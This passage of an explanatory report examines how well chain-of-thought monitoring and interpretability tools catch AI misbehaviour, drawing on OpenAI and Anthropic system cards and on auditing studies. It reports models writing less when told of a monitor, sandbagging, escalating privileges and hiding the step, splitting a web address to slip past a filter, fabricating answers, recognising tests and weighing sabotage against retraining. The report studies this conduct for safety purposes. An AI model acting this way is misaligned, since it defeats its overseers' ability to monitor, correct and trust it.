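The argument covers only harms that require long reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe harms do, particularly those that involve planning and avoiding detection, but they leave the question open. They also accept that a model could write out harmless parts of its reasoning while the incriminating parts stay in its activations. The kind of influence also matters, and *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly stress-tested monitors on explicit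 influences.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations of three types. The first type changes something in the prompt, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case, and tests whether a monitor can detect that the change influenced the answer. The second uses problems that have only a few known solutions, such as a physics question that requires one of three sets of theorems, and tests whether the monitor can identify which solution the model used. The third checks a measurable property of the result. For example, a model that passes the tests for an impossible programming task must have cheated, and the monitor should find evidence of that.

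The score is

share of real cases flagged × share of other cases correctly cleared

A monitor that flags 90% of the cheating and clears 80% of the honest work scores 0.72, and one that guesses at random scores 0.25. Unlike plain accuracy, the score doesn't change merely because one model cheats more often than another.

Evaluations of the first type need an adjustment, because nobody can tell which individual answers a hint caused. In an example from Guan and colleagues, a model chooses option D 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. The hint must have caused at least 60 of every 85 D answers, or 71%, and a monitor that flags at least that share gets full marks for catching cases. This standard is lenient because the hint may have caused more than the minimum. If the model followed the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guessed, the hint caused 94% of the D answers.

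In December 2025 OpenAI found that monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only a model's actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. It also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this takes a "monitorability tax". Monitors did badly when misbehaviour required little reasoning. For example, when every tool failed, some models lied about having finished the task, and their reasoning did not always show it.

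OpenAI's o3-mini did best in a comparison with outside models, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst. OpenAI designed the tests and used its own GPT-5 Thinking as the monitor, so another company might have got a different ranking. OpenAI could not include Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models or Anthropic's Claude 4 models, because outsiders can see only a summary of their reasoning.

### Pledges and lapses

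Korbak and colleagues published their position paper in July 2025. They included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, but wrote in a personal capacity and did not commit their employers to anything. They called monitorability an opportunity that might not last, and described several pressures that could reduce it. Reasoning models learn by trial and error, with rewards for good final answers, and much more of this training might make their written reasoning drift away from readable English. Rewarding the reasoning for looking good could make it less honest, and rewarding answers for looking good might have a similar but weaker effect. A new design might also let models reason at length without words.

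The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and consider them when training and releasing models. It did not call for a ban on grading the chain of thought during training. It said that some such training might make models safer by enough to justify a small loss of monitorability.

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models. If a model loses reward whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, it may learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. In April 2026 Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI would report monitorability results in the system cards of future frontier reasoning models, as long as monitoring remained an important part of its safety strategy. Outsiders can easily check whether the system cards include these results.

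OpenAI has not always followed its own policy. Its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* disclosed that some training runs had graded the chain of thought by mistake. The affected models were GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

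Anthropic has had similar lapses. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward in about 8% of the training episodes of Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and an earlier error had affected Opus 4.6 on a much smaller scale. Opus 4 was also trained this way, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid doing so.

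Redwood Research estimated that one person could have noticed the larger error with a few hours of work. It credited Anthropic with reporting the problem openly and noted that the company's risk report relies little on monitoring the chain of thought. One of its researchers guessed that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's do, mainly because of other aspects of their training.

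### GPT-6 Astra

In a March 2026 study, OpenAI still described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but six months later it reported that monitoring had become substantially harder. Rodriguez later said in a podcast that GPT-6 Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, and that it wrote much less once it knew someone was reading its reasoning. Both claims simplify findings in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, and each finding applies only under particular conditions.

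The first finding comes from Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that spent three days testing a near-final version of Astra for deception and sabotage in six artificial environments. Apollo could read the chain of thought for two of those days. The one-half figure applies only at the highest reasoning setting. The last two rows of the table come from separate tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

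| Measure | Astra | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions being tested (Apollo, second-highest setting) | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Reasoning mentions being tested (Apollo, highest setting) | 50.6% | Not reported |
| Reasoning mentions being tested (OpenAI, replayed coding tasks) | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Obeys instructions about how to word its reasoning | 93% | 48% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
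| Maths problems solved half the time with no written reasoning, by human working time | 30.9 minutes | 3.6 minutes (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

The rate was much lower in OpenAI's simulation, which replayed 54,218 of its employees' real coding tasks. These figures count only what the model wrote, and it may have recognised some tests without saying so. Apollo said that, because of the high awareness of being tested and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. That is narrower than Rodriguez's added claim that the testers had told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe.

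The second finding comes from OpenAI's own experiment, in which researchers instructed Astra to attack a planted target inside a cybersecurity test because it rarely did so unprompted. When they didn't mention monitoring, a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. The researchers then told Astra that such a monitor was present, without asking it to hide anything, and it wrote substantially less. The monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, and some successful attacks at the highest reasoning settings came with no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see Astra's actions still caught all of them, and OpenAI uses this kind of monitor in practice.

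Telling Astra about the monitor made little difference in another experiment, where OpenAI instructed it to do badly on purpose in a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that hid its abilities in this way.

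Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody gave it a reason to hide anything. Its reasoning was often very short or empty, and most of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol closed when the two wrote at similar length. The gap remained in the medical evaluation, where adding the patient's own diagnosis shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave seemingly independent grounds for them. Astra's final answers acknowledged the patient's opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so in this case a doctor might learn more from the answer than from the reasoning.

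The result of one direct test was consistent with the argument about hard tasks. OpenAI asked Astra to work on a programming task while secretly solving a maths problem that took it at least 1,000 tokens. A monitor with access to everything detected the maths every time, although it had instructions to look for irrelevant maths. But the argument now covers fewer tasks, since Astra can do much more without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute warned that its figure of 30.9 minutes might be too high if Astra had seen similar problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, which describes an independent test, also reports an improvement. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 sets of tasks, while GPT-5.5 had reached that level on 4.

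OpenAI is still investigating the cause. It is fairly confident that it did not grade Astra's chain of thought to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes to the model's design are not responsible. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, argues that the decline is too large for growing ability alone to explain. It points to a design change that lets the model do more computation without writing, though OpenAI considers the effect of that change small. The commentary also quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

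OpenAI released Astra anyway, on the grounds that it respected security and safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company promised not to accept a further loss of monitoring "beyond a limit", which it did not specify, unless it had new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

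## What has interpretability added to decisions about releasing models?

Interpretability has given Anthropic extra evidence about why its models misbehave and whether they recognise when they are being tested, and has led it to correct some faults in training. But when the company restricted its most capable models in 2026, it mainly cited what people could do with them. In controlled experiments, tools for examining a model's internals sometimes help auditors find a hidden flaw, but auditors find more with the best behavioural methods.

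### Searching for planted flaws

Researchers use the term "auditing game" for the kind of experiment Amodei described, in which teams search a model organism for a planted flaw. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers trained a model to exploit the weaknesses of whatever graded it and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four investigating teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and people who have learned the answer cannot repeat the game.

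*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes how Anthropic avoided this problem by having AI agents play the same game. An agent could talk to the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water.

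A single agent won 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the win rate to 42%. The researchers found that the internal tools and the search of training data were key to winning. But they developed the agents on this game, so the result may not carry over to other models.

*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, points out that with so few test models, nobody could tell whether a tool worked in general or only suited the way one model had been built. AuditBench addresses this by providing 56 models. Amodei's 2027 goal has no measure of success, and AuditBench comes close to supplying one.

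Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or faking solutions to impossible programming problems. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every copy not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger form of training. The copies trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the stronger form, according to the team's summary of the work.

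An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could submit ten guesses, and a run succeeded if any of them was right. The table shows the average over all the models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Reads or changes internals? | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue, outside the chat format | No | 58.0% |
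| Many varied prompts that make the model write the user's messages | No | 53.2% |
| Many varied opening words that the model must continue as its own answer | No | 51.6% |
| Results of an automated behavioural tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools work by getting a model to produce text that its training against confession did not cover. One model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise and behaved normally with everyone else. When one of these tools made it write the user's side of a conversation, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had learned it. None of the internal tools helped identify this behaviour.

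Internal tools helped on the easiest group, the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. Agents' success rate there rose from 40.2% with ordinary chat to an average of 46.9% across five internal tools. On the models with the stronger training, agents with internal tools did worse than agents with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points in one group and 3.8 in the other. This is discouraging for safety, because a model with dangerous aims would presumably hide them well. The best behavioural tools also lost most of their advantage on the hardest group, the models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training.

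The agents' use of the evidence was part of the problem. A model steered towards honesty often admitted to faults it did not have, and the agents pursued them. In the model that faked programming solutions, a sparse autoencoder revealed features for the format of programming-contest problems. This was a good clue, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the fakery. A more capable investigator might have done better with the same clue.

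The most favourable case for sparse autoencoders was a bias against AI regulation, which they helped detect in 8 of 16 runs, up from 1. Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, raised the count to 14, and two of the behavioural tools raised it to 15. The internal tools did help find the bias, but an auditor with good behavioural tools would not have needed them.

The comparison may even overstate how well the internal tools work. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training of this kind changes a small, readable part of a model, so a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that emerges during ordinary training. But they also cite an experiment in which auditors who could only question models failed to identify the ones that were underperforming on purpose.

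Anthropic has also tested the kind of audit it runs before a release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5, three of which the team had trained to sabotage Anthropic. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real audits, used them to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

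The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The averages hid clear evidence of the other two, which Bowman found by reading the individual conversations with the most worrying scores. In one conversation, the model's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the trial shows that reading transcripts can catch an obvious saboteur. Internal tools would be most valuable against a model that conceals its aims, but AuditBench found them weakest against such models.

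### Evidence that a model knows it is breaking a rule

Commercial models have no planted flaw to find, so it is harder to say what internal evidence adds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a search through samples of the model's training sessions. The researchers chose concepts in advance, including deception and unsafe behaviour, and found sparse autoencoder features for them. They flagged sessions where a feature was more active than in 99% of a comparison set. Another Claude model grouped the flagged sessions and discarded innocent ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

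In one session, a bug had left the model without its tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while the model considered this plan. The solution worked, so a check of the result alone would have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral ones. The company says it sometimes corrected training problems that this monitoring revealed. It did not reward or penalise the model for the activations themselves, a precaution similar to OpenAI's policy against grading the chain of thought.

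The most serious cases came from Anthropic's own use of early versions of the model. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files and found a way to run code with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and added a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for manipulation and concealment were active, and a tool that translates activations into text produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection" for this step. This internal evidence was informative because the comment gave a plausible innocent reason for disabling the code.

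Interpretability added less in a second case, because the model's written reasoning already revealed the cover-up. The model accidentally saw the answer to a task in records it had been told not to read, then submitted that answer. It wrote in its reasoning that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anthropic has not observed such cover-ups in the final version.

Anthropic also changed some of these features to see whether they affected behaviour. In a session where an early version searched for login credentials, suppressing a feature for unsafe code made the model continue the task by ordinary means instead. Amplifying the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model then treated the task as unsafe and refused. An auditor who sees the feature active therefore cannot tell whether the model is about to break a rule or stop.

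A further experiment stopped real coding sessions just before the model did something destructive, such as deleting files without being asked, and then let it continue under different kinds of steering. Steering towards calm made destructive actions more common, probably because the model deliberated less before acting. Steering towards frustration, paranoia or caution made them rarer. Without this experiment, a developer might have guessed that a calmer model would be safer.

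In June, Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states in its summary that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicate it is "aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. Behavioural tests had already revealed the actions, and the interpretability analyses were meant to show whether the model was aware of what it was doing.

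The monitoring was much more thorough than in April. Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later stages of training, then had a Claude-based investigator examine the worst cases with a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. The clearest example came from a behavioural test in which the model's instructions forbade direct internet access. After a filter blocked its first attempt to fetch a web address, the model wrote that it would check whether the network was reachable, then split the address into fragments the filter would not recognise. The autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations on those fragments referred to them as a trick to get past the filter.

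The descriptions of the model's internal activity fit deliberate evasion better than an innocent connection test, but so does the command itself, since testing a connection doesn't require splitting up the address. The internal evidence matters more in another example, where someone asked about an image that was missing from the conversation. The model described the image in detail and showed no sign of confusion. A reader could not tell from the answer alone whether the model had made a mistake or made something up, but the descriptions of its internal activity repeatedly indicated fabrication.

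Anthropic is more cautious in the detailed section than in the summary. It warns there that the descriptions alone show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. "Aware" is a strong word for such an association. The tool might also have inferred from the fragmented address, as any programmer could, that someone was evading a filter.

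Anthropic was more careful with a description that would have looked worse. In a simulated conversation, the model calmly declined to consent to retraining and promised not to sabotage anything, while descriptions of its activations included "weighing sabotage". Anthropic advised against treating this as the model's real attitude, because the whole conversation was about its objections to retraining and the tool might have picked up that theme. The advice is sensible, and it also applies to the reassuring and the merely embarrassing descriptions.

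### Evidence that a model recognises a test

Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness that Mythos Preview did not put into writing. It first removed test scenarios that openly mentioned testing, then described the model's activations at the start of each reply and checked for signs that the model recognised a test.

It found evaluation awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns, ambiguous signs in another 9.4%, and none in 83.0%. In most of the 7.6%, the model had written nothing about a test. In one case, the model refused to help buy enriched uranium, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the descriptions labeled the exchange a safety evaluation. In about 2,700 turns of real coding work inside Anthropic, only seven (roughly 0.3%) showed signs of evaluation awareness.

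These figures leave open whether the model would have behaved differently if it had not recognised the tests. To find out, Anthropic suppressed the representation of being tested. It recorded activations on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they involved a test, and took the difference as a direction v. While the model ran, the researchers changed its activations h to

h′ = h − s × v

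where s is the strength. They scaled v so that a strength of 1 was about as large as the model's typical activations. Anthropic had run similar experiments on earlier models, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. For comparison, it also steered with meaningless directions, such as the difference between sentences about a train arriving and a train leaving.

On an early version of Mythos Preview, suppressing any of three related directions at a steering strength of 0.1 made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more, mainly by helping more often with harmful requests. No conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and the model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6. This is useful evidence that ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better than it was.

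The results for Mythos 5 were harder to interpret. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness with probes, with descriptions of the model's activations, and by asking the model at the end of a conversation how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three measures gave higher scores to more suspicious scenarios, which suggests that they detect something real, but their scores were only weakly correlated across conversations.

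The disagreement matters most for the most realistic tests, which Anthropic built from its employees' real coding sessions. These tests scored about the same as genuine work on the probes but markedly higher on the other two measures. A company that used only probes would have concluded that its tests were realistic enough.

Anthropic repeated the suppression experiment at a strength of 0.01, a tenth of the earlier level. Only one of the three directions clearly both reduced mentions of testing and increased misbehaviour. The comparison directions had similar or smaller effects on misbehaviour, so some of the increase may have come from disturbing the model rather than from suppressing its awareness of the test. Anthropic concluded that evaluation awareness was probably not masking extreme misbehaviour in settings like those it tested. The lack of a dramatic change supports this conclusion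 only modestly, because the intervention was so weak.

In the transcripts with the largest changes, the model often still noted a concern in its reasoning but then went ahead, or left the concern out of its answer. Recognising a test may therefore do more to make the model act on a problem than to help it notice one.

More realistic tests may not solve this. Some dangerous situations, such as an agent finding a note from an earlier copy of itself about how to escape, are implausible however well a tester imitates them. The model's behaviour in such a test is a fair guide if it would also suspect a test when the situation was real, but could be badly misleading if it would not. Anthropic says it cannot tell which is the case, because it lacks real transcripts with comparable stakes.

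A model can also recognise during training that something is grading it. In a different version of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that this recognition was common in some coding exercises but almost never appeared in the written text. Suppressing it reduced habits that the graders seemed to reward, such as announcing that the model was following the user's instructions. Suppression mostly did not change the content of the work, and Anthropic found no serious effect on alignment. Signs of this recognition were rare in real use. Sparse autoencoders failed to detect it, probably because the idea is too complex for the features they had learned or the researchers had not labelled the right ones.

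### What it changed about releases

Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners, for defensive security work, mainly because behavioural tests had shown that the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Before using it more widely inside the company, Anthropic held its first 24-hour alignment review, which the model passed. According to the company, Mythos Preview was better aligned than any earlier Claude model by nearly every available measure.

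In June the risk of misuse was again the reason for the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share the same weights, but Fable has filters for dangerous requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology. The finding about knowingly breaking rules did not stop either release. It would be hard to design a rule that let such a finding stop a release, because Anthropic has not said how often a model would have to break rules knowingly, or how seriously, before the company held it back.

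| | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured inside the model | Features and descriptions of activations during training, reckless acts and tests | Probes on most later training; descriptions of suspicious sessions and tests |
| Main addition to behavioural evidence | Signs of concealment; unstated recognition of tests | Signs of knowing rule-breaking; unstated recognition of tests and graders |
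| Reported effect on training | Some faults corrected | Some faults corrected |
| Main reason for restricting access | Cybersecurity skills | Risk of misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biology |

The internal evidence did contribute to Anthropic's confidence in its tests. The company gave four reasons for remaining fairly confident that it could detect major alignment problems in Mythos 5. One was that suppressing the model's evaluation awareness had a limited effect. Two others were that the company had realistic data from internal use and that earlier models had behaved in public much as the tests predicted. The fourth, which it called more speculative, was that a real emergency might also look like a test to the model.

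Interpretability has a similar place in Anthropic's wider safety argument. The company's February *Risk Report* (2026) assessed the risk that its models would sabotage important work. It gave evidence under seven headings that the models could not undermine their own alignment assessment. One heading was "exploratory interpretability investigations". Others included the models' unreliability on complex tasks, exercises with model organisms, and limited opportunities for models to collude. Security controls and monitoring provided separate protection. If the interpretability tools turned out to be worthless, the argument would be weaker but would not fail.

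Anthropic then judged the sabotage risk "very low but not negligible". In its next Risk Report, published in August, the company raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models to "low", according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The commentary also describes how the company quietly revised its assessment for known chemical and biological weapons, after disclosing a gap in its filters that it had missed for eleven months. Reading a model's activations would not reveal such a lapse, which can matter as much to safety as a hidden goal.

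### What outsiders can compare

Companies' figures for evaluation awareness are not comparable. The figures in OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra cover only written mentions, while Anthropic's 7.6% for Mythos Preview includes unstated recognition. The companies also used different test scenarios, and Anthropic counted single turns. Astra's higher figures therefore do not show how much more often it recognises a test than a Claude model does.

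Some outsiders examine the documents closely. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the June card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* aimed to assess how transparent and verifiable the reporting was, rather than to test the models. The volume of material makes even this difficult. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the September models, describes a card of more than 200 pages and concentrates on what had changed.

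Readers cannot tell from a card which transcripts a company left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credited Anthropic with disclosing alarming information that it could have kept to itself, and found the August report somewhat reassuring, provided that the company was not silently omitting the worst of what it knew. To check for such omissions in the evidence from the model's internals, an outsider would need access to the model's activations and to the transcripts that Anthropic did not publish.

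## Why can interpretability not yet guarantee that a model is safe?

Outsiders with full access to a model's activations could check a company's evidence, but they could not certify the model as safe. Current tools explain only part of what a model computes, and nobody can measure how many serious problems they miss. Some researchers still want a complete account of how models work, while others would settle for tools that catch some of the problems.

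### What counts as a feature

An auditor would need a definition of "feature" before certifying that a model has no feature for deceiving its users. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) defines features as directions in a model's activations that correspond to interpretable concepts. This definition excludes any pattern that matches no human concept, even one that strongly influences the model, so an auditor using it would have no reason to look for such patterns.

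*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no general theorem shows that the features researchers recover are the unique and complete set. Theorists are still working on the question, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) appeared as recently as October. Greenspan and colleagues add that a tool's settings, such as the size of an autoencoder's dictionary, determine how fine its features are. Amodei's estimate of a billion or more concepts in a small model therefore depends on how finely one divides them, and nobody can say what share of a model's features an audit has covered.

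Developers can do some useful work without a definition of a feature, for example by training a probe for a danger they already know about. Leo Gao, the first author of OpenAI's paper on weight-sparse models, suggests a more general test in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). Researchers would describe in words when each feature is active, replace the real activations with those the descriptions predict, and check whether the model still performs as well. A set of features that passed would be good enough for many purposes, whatever a feature turns out to be. But Gao concedes that all existing methods score "precisely zero" on the strictest tests available, so researchers must use weaker ones.

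### The part nobody can explain

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) reports that such methods still leave a significant part of the activations unexplained, with "no signs" of this error going away. The team had reduced the error but could not work out what a smaller but nonzero error meant for anyone using the tool.

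The part of a model's activations that an interpretability tool fails to reconstruct might be harmless noise, but a low average error is poor evidence of that. Suppose a model misbehaves on one prompt in a million, and a tool reconstructs its activations perfectly on every other prompt but captures nothing on that one. The tool's average error would be only 0.0001%, but it would have missed the misbehaviour.

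### Several explanations for one network

Even an error-free interpretability tool might produce more than one explanation of a model. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Simple logic can do this in many ways. For example, the network could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first".

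Méloux and colleagues used a network small enough to test every possible circuit. They found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, and each had an average of 536 valid interpretations as a series of logical steps. As they increased the layer size from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, which suggests that the problem could be less severe in language models because they perform many tasks. However, the researchers acknowledge that their networks differ drastically from language models.

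Later studies have found similar ambiguity in real language models, though small ones. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a simpler question, whose answer was Simba, made the model prefer "Simba" to "Scar". The switch worked for 28 of 32 questions across three models. In 17 of the 28, two groups with no neurons in common could each cause the switch alone, so neither group was the only mechanism. Such alternatives were less common when the model was confident of its answer, although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results.

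Yavuz also showed how an experiment can mislead, using a result that most researchers would take as evidence that certain neurons helped a model identify capital cities. Setting 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. But the 12 neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question, and swapping in values from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, with no sign that they carried any information about the particular city.

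Two competent auditors could submit contradictory reports on the same model. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, analysed one standard task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, using thousands of combinations of settings from published work. Mahale turned each circuit this produced into a statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act. Two analyses chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to a large circuit in the early layers, and the second most common attributed it to a small circuit in the late layers.

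Much of that disagreement was about circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and asked which layers mattered most, the analyses disagreed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. So the method does find something real, but an auditor could not rely on it. Mahale tested only one model and one task, so larger models might give more consistent results.

One possible defence is that the circuits do the same job in different locations. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found examples of this in models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But Mahale found almost no functional agreement between circuits beyond chance, so the defence seems to hold for only some sets of circuits.

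Méloux and colleagues also consider a more practical reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. This is reasonable for a developer who can check whether a fix for a known fault works, but less helpful to an auditor who has to rule out a fault. When a researcher removes one component of a network, others often compensate ("self-repair"), so an auditor who disables one circuit for a dangerous behaviour can't assume that no other circuit would produce it.

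### The cost of checking

One way to rule out alternatives is to test every combination of components, but the number of combinations doubles with each added component. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential attention heads in GPT-2 small. Testing every combination of the model's 144 heads would take about 2 × 10⁴³ experiments, and frontier models are far larger.

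The same paper found that the work needed to certify a claim about a circuit rises with the inverse square of the gap that the experiment has to resolve, so a gap ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as much work to confirm. Auditors may also have to start again whenever a company retrains a model, because the circuit may change. In 30 small networks that had all learned the same task perfectly, the smallest circuit that met the paper's standard had two components in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

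Researchers therefore rely on shortcuts. One uses the slope of the output to estimate the effect of changing a component. Naseem notes that this takes much less computation than making the change but is less precise. Researchers can use shortcuts to find a good explanation quickly, but not to rule out other good explanations.

Automation could change this conclusion more than any of the replies above. AI agents can already run investigations that once took researchers weeks, and a developer could assign thousands of them to one model. Each experiment would be cheaper, but even a million times as many experiments would leave almost all of the 10⁴³ combinations untested. Automation is more likely to help if the agents discover a better method.

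### Planted flaws and natural ones

Even if researchers solved these problems well enough to build a practical scanner, they would still have to measure how often it worked. That requires models with known flaws, which in practice means model organisms. DeepMind's team recommends model organisms for this reason, but warns that a tool can pass a test and fail at the real job. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model thinking "I should lie now". The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but miss a model that deceived people strategically.

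AuditBench warns that planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. Nobody has measured the difference, because that would require a list of natural flaws, including the ones no tool has found.

Researchers have had success working with a model's internals on a flaw that nobody planted. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. According to DeepMind's team, the model had become much better at recognising tests, and when Anthropic's researchers suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. However, the researchers already suspected that the model could recognise tests, so the case doesn't show that a scanner would find a problem nobody had thought of. DeepMind's team also cautions that it is difficult to tell whether behaviour changes because the recognition is suppressed or because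 the intervention has a side effect.

### What a clean scan would mean

Suppose that 10% of new models have a serious hidden flaw, and that a scanner finds 70% of these flaws and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound models. All three figures are invented, and the 70% detection rate is more generous than anything researchers have demonstrated for natural flaws. This is what would happen to 1,000 models:

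| | Clean scan | Alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious hidden flaw | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No serious flaw | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

Of the 885 models with a clean scan, 30 are seriously flawed. A clean scan therefore lowers the risk of a serious flaw from 10% to about 3.4%, and any developer should want to know the result. But a developer who released 30 models with clean scans should still expect one of them to have a serious flaw.

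An alarm raises the estimated probability of a flaw from 10% to 61%, which is a good reason to delay a release and investigate. A scanner like this therefore provides better evidence that a model has a flaw than that it has none.

Amodei's goal for 2027 is for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems". This scanner would meet that goal, but so would one that found only 51% of flaws, and a clean result from that one would leave a risk of 5.4%. If a scanner found 90% of flaws, the risk would be 1.2%. To reduce it to one in 1,000, the scanner would have to find more than 99% of serious flaws. A scanner could also meet the goal by catching every harmless quirk while missing every model that concealed dangerous aims.

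The result also depends on figures that nobody knows. If the scanner found 70% of planted flaws but only 30% of natural ones, the risk after a clean scan would be 7.6% instead of 3.4%, and the developer could not tell the difference. If 30% of models were flawed, the risk after a clean scan from the original scanner would be 12%.

A second test can help a lot if it catches flaws that the first one misses. If a behavioural test had the same error rates as the scanner and its errors were independent of the scanner's, a model that passed both would have a 1.1% chance of a serious flaw. If the behavioural test missed exactly the same flaws as the scanner, the chance would still be about 3.4%.

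### Complete understanding or useful tools

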